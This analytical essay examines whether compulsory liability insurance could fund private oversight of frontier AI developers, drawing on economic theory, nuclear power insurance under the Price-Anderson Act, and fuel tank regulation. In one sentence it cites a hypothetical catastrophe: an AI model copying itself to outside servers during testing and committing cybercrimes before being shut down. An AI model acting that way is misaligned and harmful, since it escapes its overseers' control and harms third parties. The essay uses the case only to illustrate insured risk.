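# Liability and insurance as privately funded oversight of frontier AI

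## How lawsuits and insurance premiums could pay for oversight

Liability insurance pays the damages that a person or company owes to others after causing them harm. Most American states require car owners to have it, and employers have to insure against injuries to their workers. Several legal scholars and a few people in the insurance business now propose something similar for frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The insurance is meant both to compensate victims and to provide oversight. Public agencies have far less money and staff than the companies they would have to watch, and an insurer could send its own inspectors.

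The proposal needs one rule that makes developers pay for harm they cause to people outside the company (third-party liability) and another that requires them to insure against that liability. The insurer then collects premiums every year, long before any accident, and can spend part of them on engineers who examine the developer's models and security. It has a financial incentive to hire good engineers, because it pays the claims if they miss a fault that causes an accident. The government doesn't have to fund this oversight, though developers will pass some of the cost on to their customers.

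The general argument predates concern about AI. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers with government agencies as regulators of safety and argued that insurers often do better. Officials do not earn more when they prevent accidents, whereas an insurer's profits depend on how well it judges risks. Agencies also often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they regulate, and they often fall behind the companies they regulate.

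Liability can fail to fund oversight in several ways. A court may find that the developer owes nothing, or that it owes more than it has. The developer may decline to buy insurance, and the insurer may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Economists worked through most of these problems in the 1980s, with drivers and power companies in mind.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

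Two main rules decide when a company owes damages. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the company took too little care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. American courts reserve strict liability for particular cases, as Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, explain. It applies to commercial sellers of defective products, and to companies whose activities are unusual and stay highly dangerous even with reasonable care. (Some of the report's co-authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa.)

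*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) concluded that both rules give a company reason to take care, but that result assumes the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) dropped this assumption and studied injurers who own less than the harm they might do. Such injurers are judgment-proof, meaning that a court can award damages but the victims cannot collect them in full. Someone with $30,000 who faces a possible judgment of $100,000 will treat it as a loss of $30,000, so the other $70,000 does not affect how carefully he behaves. The same applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant able to do billions of dollars of damage.

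The model fits in two lines. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

*x + p(x)·h*

but a company under strict liability minimises

*x + p(x)·min(y, h)*

because it can never lose more than *y*. Once *y* is smaller than *h*, the company takes too little care, and the less it owns the less care it takes. It also goes into business too readily, since part of the expected damage falls on strangers. Negligence softens the problem of care. A company that meets the court's standard escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability its care only makes a payout less likely. But a careful company then pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much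 of the activity to take on.

Shavell showed why such a company often does not want insurance. If the man with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. In the model, a buyer who cares only about average outcomes (as economists usually assume of large firms) buys no cover if his assets are less than the harm he could cause. The economic case for making insurance compulsory is that such buyers would otherwise go without it.

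Compulsory insurance introduces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell's result depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care the policyholder takes. If it can, compulsory full cover leads to the efficient level of care, because carelessness raises the premium. If it cannot, the fully insured company in the model takes no care, and the public may be worse off than if the company had no insurance. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. With its own money at risk, the utility might have paid for better training and more frequent safety inspections. Once insured, it might not do so if the insurer cannot tell the difference.

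A company that would lose everything in an accident, with or without insurance, also has less reason to take care once it has paid the premium, because it has less left to lose. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a simpler asset requirement, which bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from the activity. It finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they cannot, the asset requirement may be better, because it does not weaken the care of the companies it lets in. However, it also shuts out companies that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case.

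### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm to outsiders, and the developer has $10bn in assets. A precaution, such as much tighter security around the models, would cost $0.3bn a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The example also assumes strict liability and an insurer whose premiums exactly equal its expected payouts.

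Expected harm is the size of the loss times its probability, which comes to $1bn a year without the precaution and $0.5bn with it. The precaution costs $0.3bn and saves society $0.5bn, so the developer ought to take it. But the developer can lose only its $10bn, so the precaution cuts its own expected loss from $0.1bn to $0.05bn. That saving is too small to give it a financial reason to spend $0.3bn.

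| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from the precaution | Does it pay at $0.3bn? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $10bn in assets | $0.05bn | No |
| Cover for the full $100bn, premium follows care | $0.5bn | Yes |
| Cover for the full $100bn, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| $20bn of cover on top of the $10bn, premium follows care | $0.15bn | No |

If the developer has full cover and a premium that depends on how much care it takes, taking the precaution cuts its premium from $1bn to $0.5bn. After paying for the precaution, it is $0.2bn better off, so checking that the precaution is in place must cost no more than that. A flat premium gives the developer worse incentives than having no insurance. Uninsured, it would at least pay $0.04bn for a precaution that halved the risk, but with a flat premium it would not buy even that, because the precaution would not lower its premium.

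A mandate with a modest policy limit (the most an insurer will pay under a policy) is the easiest kind to pass, but it can leave the developer with too little reason to take the precaution. With $20bn of cover, taking the precaution cuts the premium by $0.1bn and the developer's own expected loss by $0.05bn, which together is half the price of the precaution. The developer would need $60bn at stake to recoup the full price, which means $50bn of cover on top of its own assets. A low limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to require the precaution. Halving the risk saves the insurer only $0.1bn a year in expected claims, so if it insisted on the precaution, it would lose the customer to a rival that charged $0.1bn more and dropped the condition.

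These thresholds depend on the liability rule. If courts applied a negligence rule and treated the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing after an accident. The precaution would then be worth the money for any developer with at least $30bn of its own assets, half the threshold under strict liability. This is the stronger incentive that Shavell attributes to negligence. It depends on courts knowing about the precaution and victims being able to prove that the developer didn't take it, both of which are difficult when the technology is new.

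This developer also would not buy insurance voluntarily, because going uninsured costs it $0.1bn a year in expected losses, while full cover plus the precaution costs $0.8bn.

A flat premium does have one use. A developer whose models earned $0.4bn a year would keep running them if it had no insurance, and would stop if it had to pay $1bn for cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes this argument about AI. Even if insurers set premiums only by such crude measures as company size and scale of deployment, he writes, the premiums will rise with activity and slow the race between developers. Fair enough, but it is a brake on how much the developers do. It gives them no reason to do it more safely, and it needs no inspectors. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the market for AI insurance, and states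 that the company did not fund his research.)

### What insurers can do to reduce losses

To charge careful customers less, an insurer has to find out how careful they are. This is part of underwriting, the assessment an insurer makes before deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers start with long application forms and back them up with checks, such as site surveys for pollution policies. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method. The insurer accepts most answers as given, investigates closely only the customers who later file a claim, and cancels the policy if it finds a serious falsehood. The threat of cancellation keeps applicants honest at little cost. This method suits small claims better than catastrophes, because if an insurer cancels the policy after a $100bn accident, the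 victims can seek compensation only from the developer, which might have just $10bn.

An insurer can build what it learns about a policyholder into the premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken risk-based premiums to a tax on danger, because the policyholder sees how much each precaution would save and buys the ones that are worth the cost. They report that environmental insurers take up to 30% off the premium of companies that join private schemes with stricter codes and on-site audits. A deductible leaves the first part of every loss with the policyholder. It requires no knowledge of the policyholder's behaviour, so it is the natural fallback for an insurer that cannot observe how careful the policyholder is.

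Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, refuse to insure a company, or refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the terms. Refusing to insure a company is a weak threat when insurance is voluntary, but when the law requires insurance, a company that no insurer will accept has to stop operating. This gives the insurer's inspector a power close to licensing.

Insurers often combine inspection with advice. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how the operator disposes of waste, and insurers of workplace injuries coach employers on workplace layout and training. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors. Policyholders know which precautions they have taken, but an insurer with many customers can better judge how much each precaution is worth.

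Of the tools insurers have for reducing risk, safety research and lobbying are the least tied to individual contracts. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for mandatory airbags. Home insurers built a laboratory that simulates hurricanes, and the industry rates local building codes, which puts pressure on the governments that write them. A homeowner who buys fire-resistant materials also protects his neighbours, but he pays for the materials alone, so he spends too little on them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from every fire-resistant house. Trout sees the same pattern in AI, where each developer pays for its own safety research but its competitors get much of the benefit. An insurer of several developers would capture more of that benefit through lower claims.

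### The dispute over whether insurers reduce harm

Everyone agrees that insurers have these tools, but there is disagreement about whether an insured industry causes less harm than an uninsured one once moral hazard is taken into account.

Ben-Shahar and Logue think that insurance can reduce harm and sometimes does. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples range from product liability to tax. For workplace injuries, they report direct evidence that safety improved when insurers tied premiums to an employer's record, especially at larger firms. Trout adds that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers liable and insurers'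 safety engineers had started work. But machinery and working practices also changed in those years, so the decline doesn't show how much insurers contributed.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who published the main critique in 2022, object to comparing insurance with regulation. They argue that insurance makes policyholders less careful, and that most of what insurers do afterwards restores some of that care. They call this damage control rather than regulation.

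If the developer in the worked example buys a flat-rate policy covering everything above a $10bn deductible, the policy costs $0.9bn a year. That leaves the developer $9.1bn to lose, and the precaution now saves it about $0.046bn. The deductible removes nearly all the moral hazard, but the developer is still slightly less careful than it would be with no insurance. An advocate of insurance who compared this developer with one whose policy had no deductible would count the difference as a success.

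Critics also doubt that competition pushes insurers towards safety. Trout's own list of their examples includes insurers that charged too little to gain market share, failed to cooperate with one another, or taught their customers to tick boxes. In cyber insurance, where insurers have a poor record of pricing by risk, some supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's expected payout but raises the chance of another breach. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that any one insurer gains in the short term when its customers become safer, but insurers as a group need risk to persist because without it they would have nothing to sell.

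Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts much of this and tries to say when each side is right. He argues that an insurer cannot improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care, so it can help only where something has distorted the company's incentives. The best-known distortion is having too few assets to pay for the harm. He adds competitive pressure to cut corners, the expectation of a government bailout, and founders who are too optimistic about rare disasters. The worse the distortion, the more an insurer could improve the company's behavior. Whether it does depends on who the policyholders are, what kind of risk they run, what kind of insurer covers them, and how many insurers compete for their business.

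Insurers should matter most for rare accidents that do more than $100 million of damage to third parties, because companies face almost no market pressure to prevent them. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Insurers can add little when a product hurts its buyers, because a careless maker already loses customers and reputation. The scheme doesn't cover deliberate attacks, since nobody can buy insurance for harm they mean to cause.

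Trout's argument is short on evidence. It rests mainly on economic theory, and he does not try to estimate the size of the effect. The strongest case he gives for insurers is also the one in which they learn least from experience. At odds of one in a hundred per year, a developer could go decades without a claim whether or not it took the precaution. An insurer would have to base the premium on engineering judgment, and might not discover a mistake for a generation. Trout argues that insurers with enough of their own money at risk will pay for that engineering work because past claims cannot guide them. He does not expect the ordinary market to produce such insurers, so he wants the law to require developers to buy catastrophe cover from a dedicated insurer, preferably one they own together.

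## Nuclear power in the United States: insurers that inspect reactors

American reactor operators have had to carry accident insurance since 1957. They buy liability cover from the only pool of insurers that sells it, and the pool sends engineers to inspect their plants. A company the operators own together insures the plants themselves. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators also set up an institute that inspects its members. No reactor accident under this system has done more damage to the public than the first layer of private insurance could pay for, so people who think insurers can regulate an industry often cite nuclear power. However, the federal government has inspected the same reactors throughout, which weakens the example.

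### Why reactors needed their own law

According to Trout, the federal government wanted private utilities to build nuclear plants in the 1950s, but most utilities refused without affordable insurance. Insurers could offer little. They normally set prices using years of past claims and spread the risk over thousands of customers, but reactors were few and had no claims history, and a single bad accident could have cost more than an insurer owned.

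The utilities' reluctance doesn't quite fit the theory of judgment-proof companies. Under that theory, Shavell's small utility should have gone ahead and left its neighbours to bear most of the damage. Executives seem to have feared ruin more than the model assumes. They may also have been bargaining for a limit on liability, which was worth a lot to them.

Congress gave them that limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor builders had to buy a limited amount of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more per accident at no charge, according to EBSCO. The total was $560 million, so private insurers covered only about $60 million. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* (2011) calls the insurance requirements of nuclear power's first two decades "seriously inadequate".

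Congress later moved most of the government's share to the operators. It has extended the Act five times, most recently in 2024, through the end of 2065.

### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the current layers in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They apply to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, which includes every commercial reactor now operating in the country.

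| Layer | Who pays | Most that it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The insurers' pool, from premiums it has already collected | $500m per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Every operator, after the accident | About $158m per reactor, or $15bn from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | The same operators | About $7.9m per reactor, or $0.75bn |
| Anything above about $16.3bn | Congress decides | No set amount |

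The private policy covers injury, illness, death and property damage outside the plant, as well as living expenses for people who have to evacuate. Ordinary American home and business policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so victims have nowhere else to claim. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so each claim leaves less for later ones. The limit was $450 million until 2024, according to EBSCO, and Trout notes that it has barely risen since 1957 after inflation.

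The second layer is much larger, but nobody has paid into it. It consists of each operator's promise to contribute after an accident, wherever it happens. The law limits these contributions to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait years for the last of their money. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

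If an accident did $10bn of damage to outsiders, the insurers' pool would pay the first $500 million. The operators would pay the other $9.5bn over about four years, at $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The company whose reactor failed would pay the same amount per reactor as a company with a spotless safety record. If it owned one reactor, it would bear about 1% of the damage, which is a weak incentive to be careful. But sharing the bill gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, which an ordinary liability rule would not.

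No one has ever had to use this second layer. The largest payout under the Act followed Three Mile Island, when the pools had $140 million available. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use (some did, returning several thousand dollars). The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action by people who lived near the plant. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. Property insurers paid the plant's operator about $300 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*.

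### Putting all the liability on the operator

The Act requires a reactor's owner to assume all liability for damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier or contractor was at fault. After a severe release of radiation (an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" in the statute), the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Victims then have little need to prove carelessness, which brings the rule close to strict liability.

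Channelling liability to the operator helps insurers because they would have to divide their limited capacity if the reactor's designer, builder and operator each needed separate cover against the same meltdown. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that exclusive liability also reduces lawsuits over who was to blame. The drawback is that suppliers, who don't face damages, will take extra care only if the operator's contract or the NRC's rules require it.

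Congress went further for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The department reimburses them for all of their liability, so an accident would cost them nothing in damages. The department can fine them for safety violations instead, and employees and directors who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties.

The law on smaller releases is less settled. State law governs lawsuits over them unless it conflicts with the Act, and federal appeals courts are split on whether an operator that complied with every federal safety rule can still be liable. Most that have considered the question say it cannot. The Eighth Circuit ruled otherwise in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.*, a case brought by Missouri residents who blame stored radioactive material for their cancers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in May 2026, according to the National Law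 Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). That article counts three appeals courts that disagree with the Eighth Circuit, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five.

Where compliance with federal rules is a complete defence, liability gives an operator no reason to do better than the NRC's minimum, and its insurer no reason to ask for more. Compliance is not a complete defence in the Eighth Circuit, so operators there have a reason to exceed the minimum and insurers have a reason to ask them to.

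Channelling does not reassure everyone, either. Japan had agreed to finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama as part of a $40bn project. The deal stalled because its lenders feared that they might have to pay for an American meltdown, according to a Financial Times report reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials promised the lenders verbally that they would not have to pay, but the lenders did not have that promise in legal form.

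### The inspectors from American Nuclear Insurers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a joint underwriting association, a pool of ordinary insurance companies that together cover a risk none would take alone. It has 22 member companies, according to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. ANI sells all the liability cover the Act requires and administers the second layer.

The insurer's engineers regularly inspect the plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. They also use their findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout takes these details from Gudgel's 2022 study of insurers as private regulators. Gudgel also found that the rating correlates with the NRC's reports on the plants and with a safety index that the industry's institute usually keeps private. The engineers can evidently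 tell better plants from worse ones, but it is harder to know whether they notice anything the NRC has missed, because a rating that added nothing to the NRC's assessments would also correlate with them.

Premiums are small relative to the cover, averaging about $1.5 million per site in 2025 for $500 million of cover. The premium for a site with only one reactor was about $1.1 million. Additional reactors at a site are insured at a discount because they share the limit. SWK gives an average of about $1.3 million per site for 2022.

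At those prices a surcharge can't do much to change an operator's behaviour. Even if good engineering cut the premium to zero, the average site would save only $1.5 million a year, so the premium alone could never justify a precaution that costs more than that. Much of the difference between premiums has also had little to do with care. In 1981 a plant paid more mainly because its reactor was larger or it was near more people and more valuable property.

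ANI's stronger option would be to refuse cover altogether, which could stop a plant from running because no other pool sells the compulsory policy. Trout argues that the monopoly also lets ANI make tiresome demands and pay for safety research without helping a rival.

ANI has money at stake, but it can lose at most $500 million at a site, however large the accident. The operators pay the next $15bn. This corresponds to the policy with a modest limit in the earlier worked example. ANI would save money from a precaution that made a small accident less likely, but not from one that reduced a $10bn accident to a $1bn accident.

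### The mutual and the institute

The operators' own insurer has more to lose from each accident. The Three Mile Island accident showed that cleaning up a ruined reactor could cost more than its owner could pay, so the NRC began to require property insurance at every reactor site. The minimum coverage is now $1.06bn, and the money must go towards stabilising and decontaminating the reactor.

Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently provides that cover. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. They share the losses when a member has an accident, and in good years they get some of the surplus back or pay less for their next policy. NEIL began by insuring a different loss, the cost of the electricity a utility has to buy elsewhere when an accident shuts a reactor for more than six months. ANI reinsures part of NEIL's property business, so both insurers have a stake in some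 of the same accidents.

NEIL's policies cover the operator's own property, not compensation for the public. But a meltdown that harms the neighbours will nearly always have wrecked the reactor first, so an insurer that tries to protect the reactor will usually protect the neighbours too. This alignment is fortunate for nuclear safety, but it would not exist in an industry whose products could hurt outsiders without damaging its own equipment.

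NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the body the industry founded after Three Mile Island to regulate itself. INPO inspects plants, accredits training programmes and circulates warnings about faults that one operator has found and others may share. It also tracked unexpected reactor shutdowns, worked out their causes and recommended remedies. An industry committee had set a target for 1985 of no more than three unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor. INPO then helped set tougher goals, and by 1990 the average had fallen to about 1.6.

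The standard account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). The title refers to the operators, because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them and, under the Price-Anderson Act, require all of them to pay. That gave well-run utilities a reason to press badly run ones to improve. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, a utility ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

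Commentators have generally judged INPO to be very effective. INPO could frighten the board partly because a federal agency with the power to close the plant was reading the same warnings. Trout lists the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made self-regulation work, along with peer pressure and the industry's shared reputation. NEIL required the utilities it insured to belong to INPO, which kept them from leaving when the criticism became unpleasant. That may be the mutual's most useful contribution, and it came from a condition of cover rather than from the premium.

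INPO also had an interest in defending the nuclear industry. In 1982 it reviewed a government analysis of near-accidents at reactors and concluded that it overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty. In its own calculation, INPO added the years of operation from 1979 to 1982 but not the near-accidents from those years, and assumed that repairs prompted by Three Mile Island would work as expected, both of which lowered the estimate.

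### Did insurers predict the accident rate better than the government?

To support his case for nuclear insurers, Trout cites a 1981 study which, by his account, found that their premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's Rasmussen Report had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout adds that a 1992 NRC analysis showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

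The Rasmussen Report dates from 1975, when the newly created NRC published it as an update to an older risk study, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* recounts. It was a deliberate attempt to estimate how often reactors would melt down. The 1981 study was something else. Its subject was a proposed insurance pool for the cost of dismantling reactors, and its authors needed a rough probability of an accident that would close a plant for good. They inferred one from what insurers charged, using this formula:

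*P·A = R·F·(1 − N) / S*

*P* is the yearly probability of a large claim, *R* the premium, *N* the share of the premium spent on expenses, *F* the share of losses that comes from large accidents, and *S* the size of a large claim. *A* covers profit, refunds and investment income. For ANI's liability policy, the average premium was $380,000, expenses took 30% of it, and nearly all losses came from large accidents. For a large claim of $73 million to $93 million, the formula gives a *P* between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353. For the pools that insured the reactors themselves, it gives a *P* between 1 in 327 and 1 in 571.

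So 1 in 400 is a fair summary of the range. But it measures how quickly premiums would pay for a big claim, and premiums include whatever the insurers added for profit or for their own uncertainty. An insurer may well charge a high price because it doesn't know how dangerous a reactor is.

A bigger problem is that the premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, while the Rasmussen Report had to make its estimate before the accident. By 1981 the larger American reactors had run for a total of 416 reactor-years, and one had suffered an accident that ended its working life. Anyone could have divided one accident by 416 reactor-years and got roughly 1 in 400 without inspecting a plant.

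A footnote to the 1981 study contains a fairer comparison. In 1973 another analyst made a similar calculation from the price of the last million dollars of liability cover and arrived at 1 in 1,700. The 1981 study casts doubt on his method, because operators had to buy the whole policy and the price of its top slice might not mean anything. Still, his figure came before the accident and was more than ten times as pessimistic as the government's. On that basis I would give the insurers credit for caution, but much less than the 1-in-400 figure suggests.

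The 1992 analysis doesn't settle the matter, because the staff trusted only the trend it showed. Taylor (1992) sent the analysis to the NRC's chairman in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* and warned that the absolute frequency of core damage was very uncertain.

### Who made the reactors safer

For each year since 1969, the NRC's staff had collected the events that might have led to core damage, estimated how close each one came, added up the results and divided by the number of reactor-years. The resulting index fell sharply after the 1970s. A few near-disasters had dominated that decade, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant that made up 93% of the total for 1975, and the 1980s had nothing comparable. Milder events continued at about the same rate, so the improvement came mostly from having fewer near-disasters. Because near-disasters were so rare,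 luck could account for some of the improvement.

The staff credited much of the fall to rules that the NRC imposed after Three Mile Island. For example, operators had to improve the backup pumps that supply cooling water, which made those systems 5 to 100 times more reliable. They also had to redesign control rooms and write emergency procedures that a crew could follow before it knew what had gone wrong. Taylor's report, which doesn't mention insurers, also praises INPO and concludes that nobody can measure how much of the progress came from the NRC, INPO or the utilities.

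The improvements that the report describes in detail clearly came from the NRC, which wrote the rules and could enforce them. However, the NRC was assessing its own work and was unlikely to give ANI much praise. Insurers might also have helped through INPO, because NEIL made membership compulsory. But I know of no comparable list of repairs that insurers demanded and the NRC had overlooked. Without one, the nuclear case shows at most that insurers can work usefully beside a strong regulator.

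In 1981 a site with one reactor paid an average of $380,000 for $160 million of liability cover, or about 0.24% of the limit. In 2025 such a site paid about 0.22%, although more than four decades had passed without another accident like Three Mile Island. The comparison is inexact because ANI's 1981 policies could return part of the premium when losses were low. Even so, insurers that were closely tracking the risk might have been expected to cut their prices further.

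The nuclear industry pays for its public inspectors through regulatory fees, as well as for its private ones through insurance. The NRC proposed to collect about $820 million in fees from the companies it regulates for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).

The balance between NRC regulation and insurers' inspections may be about to change. The NRC has proposed more flexible licensing requirements for reactors, in what it calls its most comprehensive licensing update in decades. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the proposal follows an executive order telling the agency to concentrate on encouraging new nuclear power. If the final rules are looser, insurers will have a better chance to show what their inspections can do alone.

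### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics have long called the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy, because reactor owners would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 accident at Fukushima did more than $90bn of damage to the public, several times the American cap on liability for an accident at one reactor. The cap lowers owners' insurance costs and so makes nuclear electricity look cheaper than it is.

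The value of the liability cap depends mostly on how often one expects a catastrophe. Suppose that one meltdown in ten does $100bn of damage, of which the industry pays $16.3bn and the cap relieves it of the other $83.7bn. At the Rasmussen Report's rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected uncovered loss is about $0.4 million per reactor per year, less than the average liability premium. At 1 in 400, it is about $21 million, which would be a serious cost for a power plant. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the argument over the subsidy continues. People who agree on everything about the Act can still reach estimates that differ fiftyfold because they assume different meltdown rates.

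Supporters reply that the Act gives victims money they might otherwise never receive, and gives it sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so victims are better off with a legal cap set well above the company's assets, and compulsory insurance up to that cap, than with unlimited liability that the company could not pay.

I find this convincing for a small utility but less so for a large one. Without the Act, a company with $30bn in assets would have had to pay most of the cost of a $20bn accident itself. Under the Act, it pays about $166 million for each reactor it owns. The Congressional Research Service notes that the industry still insists it cannot build new reactors without the cap, which suggests that the cap lowers its costs.

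The subsidy is more obvious for small reactors. Those under 100 megawatts are not part of the second layer and carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of private cover. The government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. The American Nuclear Society puts the federal share at up to $500 million. NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water, and a single $74 million policy would cover all six. A plant with six larger reactors, of 120 megawatts each, counts as one reactor when the industry has to pay for an accident, which cuts its maximum contribution from $995.6 million to $165.9 million.

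Some critics wanted to keep compulsory cover and increase it. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that if insurers would not offer adequate liability cover, the utilities should create their own compensation fund. The second layer partly does this, but the utilities keep the money until it is needed.

### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Most other countries with reactors follow the same basic plan, which was set by two treaties from the 1960s. The Paris Convention mainly covers western Europe, and the Vienna Convention has more widely scattered members. Both place liability on the operator whether or not it was careless, and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. They set minimum amounts that governments can exceed, and many governments add public money, according to *Nuclear Liability*, a guide to the international rules.

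The minimums are low by American standards. The revised Paris Convention requires at least €700 million from the operator, and the revised Vienna Convention requires at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's reserve unit), or a little over $400 million. Neither convention requires all other operators to contribute after an accident, as the American second layer does, so a French operator has no direct financial reason under the treaty to worry about a badly run plant in Spain.

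Radiation crosses borders, so the treaties also set where victims can sue. Normally the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all the claims, including those from neighbouring member states. This prevents the operator from being sued in several countries at once and the first court to act from giving all the money to local residents. People in a country outside the treaty may have no such protection, although a later protocol links the Paris and Vienna systems for countries that join it.

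The United States belongs to neither treaty, but it has joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. That convention took effect in 2015 and adds an international layer of compensation above each country's own, worth up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States. American law requires suppliers of nuclear equipment and services, whom channelling otherwise protects, to pay for any US contribution. In 2025 the Department of Energy was still working out how to divide that cost among them.

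## Fuel tanks, oil wells and industrial pollution: what compulsory cover changed

American reactors have had too few accidents to show whether insurance makes them safer, but underground fuel tanks leak thousands of times a year. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to prove they can pay for the damage. In some states, owners could join a public fund that charged everyone the same fee. Elsewhere they had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Michigan moved from a public fund to private insurance in 1995 while its neighbours kept their funds, so economists could compare how leaks changed. Their work is probably the strongest evidence that insurance priced by risk can prevent accidents.

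### The rule for fuel tanks

Most underground fuel tanks belong to gas stations. Before 1990, nearly all of them had a single wall of bare steel, which slowly corrodes in damp soil. Leaks grow worse until someone repairs them, and in bad cases a town has to close its wells. According to Yin, Kunreuther and White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), a serious leak can easily cost more to clean up than a small station will earn in its remaining life. That makes many station owners judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

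In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate the tanks. The agency's 1988 rules set technical standards, required owners to report leaks promptly, and made them show that they could pay for cleanup and for harm to third parties. The minimum cover is $1 million per leak for most businesses that sell fuel and $500,000 for other owners (EPA 2011). Most owners meet the requirement through private insurance or a state fund.

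A private insurer must first pay the whole bill, including the deductible, and then collects the deductible from the owner. The owner still loses money from every leak, but the cleanup doesn't have to wait while the insurer and owner argue about who pays.

### Flat fees and risk-based premiums

Private cover was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, and station owners protested that the rule would put them out of business. Many states responded by creating public funds, financed mostly by a tax of about one cent per gallon on motor fuel. Owners also typically paid $100 per tank each year. The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank and a rusting one, and it didn't rise after a leak.

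The funds were supposed to require compliance with the federal technical standards. But an EPA official told Yin and colleagues that states often paid owners who had violated those standards. Owners and legislators had come to regard the money as an entitlement, and refusing a claim would have left the leaked fuel in the ground.

The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has a similar weakness. It helps to pay for oil spills when the company responsible can't pay or has reached its legal liability limit, and most of its money comes from a per-barrel tax on oil. A shipper with a perfect record pays the same rate as one with a history of spills. The company still owes the costs up to its limit, so it has a reason to prevent ordinary spills, but the fund gives it little reason to prevent one that would cost far more.

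Private tank insurers charge according to risk. These were the base premiums of one large insurer, Zurich, in 2004, per tank per year for $1 million of cover:

| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 16–20 years | $760–1,030 | $365–426 |
| 26–30 years | $1,450–1,690 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

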